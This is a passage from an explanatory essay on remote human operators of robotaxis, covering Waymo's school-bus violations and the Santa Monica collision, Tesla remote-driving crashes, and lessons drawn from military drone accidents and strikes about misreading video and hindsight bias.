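The causes of the other incidents after the update are still unknown. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall worked (a "recall query"), covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents occurred after Waymo completed the fix, and that it would look for their causes. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software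 Fix* (2026) points out that the total number is hidden and that a query is not a finding. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

"Most" is hard to interpret without the total. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, so if NHTSA's count covers a longer period after the update, the rate could have fallen even though more incidents came later. People were also watching for violations by then, which may have increased the number reported. The figure shows that the update didn't end the violations, but not how many involved a remote operator.

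Waymo could have prevented the Austin error, whatever its cause, by not driving at the usual school pick-up and drop-off times. By November 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to stop driving at those times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email sent on NHTSA's behalf, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Koopman reports that Waymo refused the district's request. Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep away from the buses, but as far as Koopman knows, it did neither.

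Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, and Waymo's defenders could argue that if people in ordinary cars replaced the robotaxis at school hours, some of them would pass buses too. But Koopman's rough calculation is that Waymo's record with school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Even if that estimate is several times too high, a pause of a few hours a day until somebody knew the cause seems reasonable.

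### The collision in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the Austin error, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last of five cars in a queue and ran across the road through the gap in front of it. The Waymo car, empty and travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

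The NTSB mentions no remote operator before the collision, and one could hardly have prevented it. If an operator had been watching live, with a reaction time of one second and a delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction, the car would have travelled about 10 metres between the girl's appearance and the arrival of the command to brake. The questions for investigators are therefore about the ADS and the car's speed. The limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

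Afterwards, a remote operator, also in Novi, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. This was a much better use of a remote operator than the question in Austin, because the operator knew there had been a collision, the car had stopped, and calling for help doesn't require fine judgement about an image.

Deciding whether to move the car was harder, because an operator who moves a car after a collision has to know that nobody is under it or beside it. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet when it tried to pull over by itself. In Santa Monica, the girl had walked to the kerb on the Waymo car's side of the street. In its preliminary account, the NTSB does not explain how the operator checked where she was.

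### Crashes with a remote driver

Tesla's remote operators, unlike Waymo's, are allowed to drive a car themselves, at up to 10 mph. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, but until May 2026 Tesla had the descriptions of its crashes blacked out as business secrets. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes in which a remote operator was driving.

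| Crash | Why the operator took over | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after climbing the kerb | 8 mph |
| Austin, January 2026 | The employee on board requested help with navigation | A barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| Houston, May 2026 | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

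Tesla's descriptions cover how the cars moved but not what the operators saw or intended. The Houston operator probably believed the grass was safe to drive on. Someone standing there could have checked the ground first by walking over it. The barricade is more puzzling, because barricades are meant to be easy to see. At that speed, an ordinary delay adds little more than a metre to the stopping distance, so the operator probably saw the barricade late or misjudged how close it was. This is only a guess, because Tesla has not disclosed its delays.

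Both Austin cars also had an employee on board as a safety monitor, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports that the monitor in the July crash had minor injuries. It is unclear why neither monitor prevented the impact. Each may have had too little time, or may have assumed that the person who had just taken control would brake.

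The 10 mph limit made these crashes less severe but did not prevent them. The limit is worth having because a car at 10 mph carries one-ninth of the energy it has at 30 mph, but speed did not cause the operators to steer into a fence and a tree stump. Having the car brake for obstacles no matter who is steering would be a stronger safeguard. The car might then have stopped for the barricade, though probably not for the stump.

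The number of such crashes has since grown. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla who writes under a pen name, found five among the 43 robotaxi crashes that Tesla had reported by November. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took over. Two of the five reports did not list a remote operator in the driver-type field, so a search of the database by that field alone would miss them.

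Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. This is a real difference between the companies, but it can't show that remote assistance is safer than remote driving. Waymo's operators don't steer, so its reports would not describe them as driving. Their mistakes consist of giving bad advice, and the wrong answer in Austin did not lead to a crash.

Every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek observes and Loynds (2026) repeats in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, but this is inevitable because crash reports contain only crashes. Five crashes in 100 takeovers would be alarming, while five in 50,000 might be better than a driver in the car would manage. Electrek acknowledges that nobody outside Tesla can calculate the crash rate without knowing how often its operators intervene.

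### A lever with two meanings

Crews of remotely piloted aircraft fly or aim the machine themselves, while a Waymo operator supervises an autonomous system. But investigators have published far more about what the aircraft crews saw, said and did.

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The NTSB's accident report traces the crash to a lever on the ground station's consoles. The station had two nearly identical consoles, one for flying the aircraft and one for its camera, and the pilot could transfer control of the aircraft between them. Operators usually left the camera console's lever in the middle position, which locked the camera's iris. On whichever console was controlling the aircraft, that same position cut off fuel to the engine.

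The flying console froze, and the pilot transferred control to the camera console. The checklist required pilots to match the levers first, but the pilot did not follow it, and the transfer shut down the engine.

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not work out why, and cut the radio link. A Predator B that loses its link is supposed to climb and fly a set route until contact returns. Cutting the link would have been a reasonable way to gain time if the only fault had been in the ground station. But the aircraft had no engine power and could not climb. It sank too low for the radio to reach it and hit the ground.

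The consoles had frozen nine times in the previous three months. The pilot, who had only 27 hours' experience on this model, may have assumed the new problem was another freeze, although the cause was a lever within arm's reach. Unlike someone on board, the pilot could not hear the engine stop.

The NTSB blamed the missed checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the ground station. It listed the unresolved freezes and weak oversight as contributing factors. Its recommendations included changes to prevent accidental engine shutdowns and warnings that put the most urgent fault first. A console that blocks a transfer until the levers match would protect even a pilot in a hurry. Remote driving desks carry a similar risk if the steering wheel confirms a path in one mode and turns the car's wheels in another.

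### From children to adolescents

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, killing as many as 23 civilians. A Predator crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed comments to the crew. A special forces commander on the ground, who could not see the vehicles, relied on what the crew told his team.

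The soldiers had heard radio messages suggesting that Taliban fighters were gathering, so the crew began with a plausible threat in mind and interpreted ambiguous sights to fit it. When the travellers stopped to pray, a crew member took it as a sign that they were Taliban, although praying at dawn is ordinary in Afghanistan. Later the vehicles turned away from the soldiers, and some of the Americans took this for an attempt to outflank them. Since both approaching and turning away could be seen as hostile, hardly any movement would have seemed innocent.

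The analysts reported at least one child. The crew doubted this aloud, and in later exchanges with the ground team the description changed to adolescents or teenagers. A member of the ground team replied that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous. A report that should have raised the question of whether these were families became a description of young fighters, though no single step in the exchange was a lie.

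Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US military's investigation, found that the commander had not understood who was in the vehicles or where they were heading. He blamed the Predator crew for reporting inaccurately and command posts for failing to pass on evidence that the vehicles were no threat. The forest fire commanders whom Taynor and colleagues studied kept track of who had said what, but the commander in Uruzgan received the analysts' doubts only after the crew had reworded them. He might have hesitated if he had read "at least one child" in the analysts' own words, together with the crew's objection.

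### Eight hours of watching one car

A similar error occurred in Kabul on 29 August 2021, despite more time and a steadier view. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport. American intelligence expected another attack and had linked it to a white Toyota Corolla. Drone crews followed such a car for about eight hours. They saw the driver stop at a building they considered suspicious, and saw men load what the crews took for explosives. A drone then fired a missile at the car in the courtyard of a house, killing ten civilians, including seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had been carrying water containers.

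Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike and called it an honest mistake. He attributed it to communication failures and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Each observation was consistent with an attack, but white Corollas are very common in Kabul, and people there carry containers every day. Eight hours of such observations added little evidence of a threat, because nearly all of them would have looked the same whether or not Ahmadi was dangerous.

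The surveillance video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch. According to Said, a viewer who wasn't looking for the child could easily miss them. CNN reported that the CIA had warned of civilians at the site, possibly including children, but only seconds before the missile hit.

Said recommended assigning someone in the strike team to argue against the prevailing interpretation. That person needs some power to delay a decision, because otherwise the team can hear the objection and proceed regardless.

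The military at first described the strike as a success. New York Times reporters challenged that account using interviews with people who had known Ahmadi and security camera footage from his workplace, which showed him filling the containers with water. This kind of information was available on the ground but could not be seen from above.

### Errors that did no harm and help that worked

Errors in war are a poor guide to how often a robotaxi operator will misread a street, because soldiers expect enemies to hide and drone crews decide whether to kill. Robotaxi investigations start from a bad outcome, so they can't show how often remote help prevents one.

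Suppose cars sent operators the question about a school bus 10,000 times in a year, and the operators answered correctly 9,980 times. If the ADS alone would have been right 9,500 times, the operators would have prevented 480 illegal passes, but the public would see only the 20 that remained. If the ADS alone would have been right 9,990 times, there would have been 10 more illegal passes with the operators than without them, and the public record would look the same.

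A company could find out which is true. When the ADS resolves a request before the operator has answered, the operator could finish answering anyway in a sample of cases, with no effect on the car, and reviewers could compare the answer with what the ADS did. These would mainly be easier requests, since the ADS resolved them by itself. For harder ones, engineers could rerun the recorded scene in a simulator without the operator's answer.

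The number of known errors depends on how the cars were observed. Koopman notes that Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, while reports from Atlanta depended on bystanders. In a city without bus cameras, the same mistake might never have reached the NTSB.

### What looks obvious afterwards

In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people accounts of historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the endings as more likely than the others did, and thought they would have expected them even without being told.

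A reader of the Austin case has the same advantage over the operator. The lights and the stop arms appear in the first few lines of the NTSB's account, and readers know that the correct answer was "Yes". The operator had to answer the question from a video, perhaps within a few seconds. Likewise, anyone who watches the Kabul video now knows to look for the child.

Investigators could correct for this by mixing the Austin recording into a batch of ordinary requests and showing it to operators who haven't heard of the case, giving them the same screen and the same time to answer. If one in a hundred answered "No", the original operator probably made a slip, and retraining might be enough. If thirty in a hundred did, the picture or the question would be mostly at fault, and replacing the operator would change very little.
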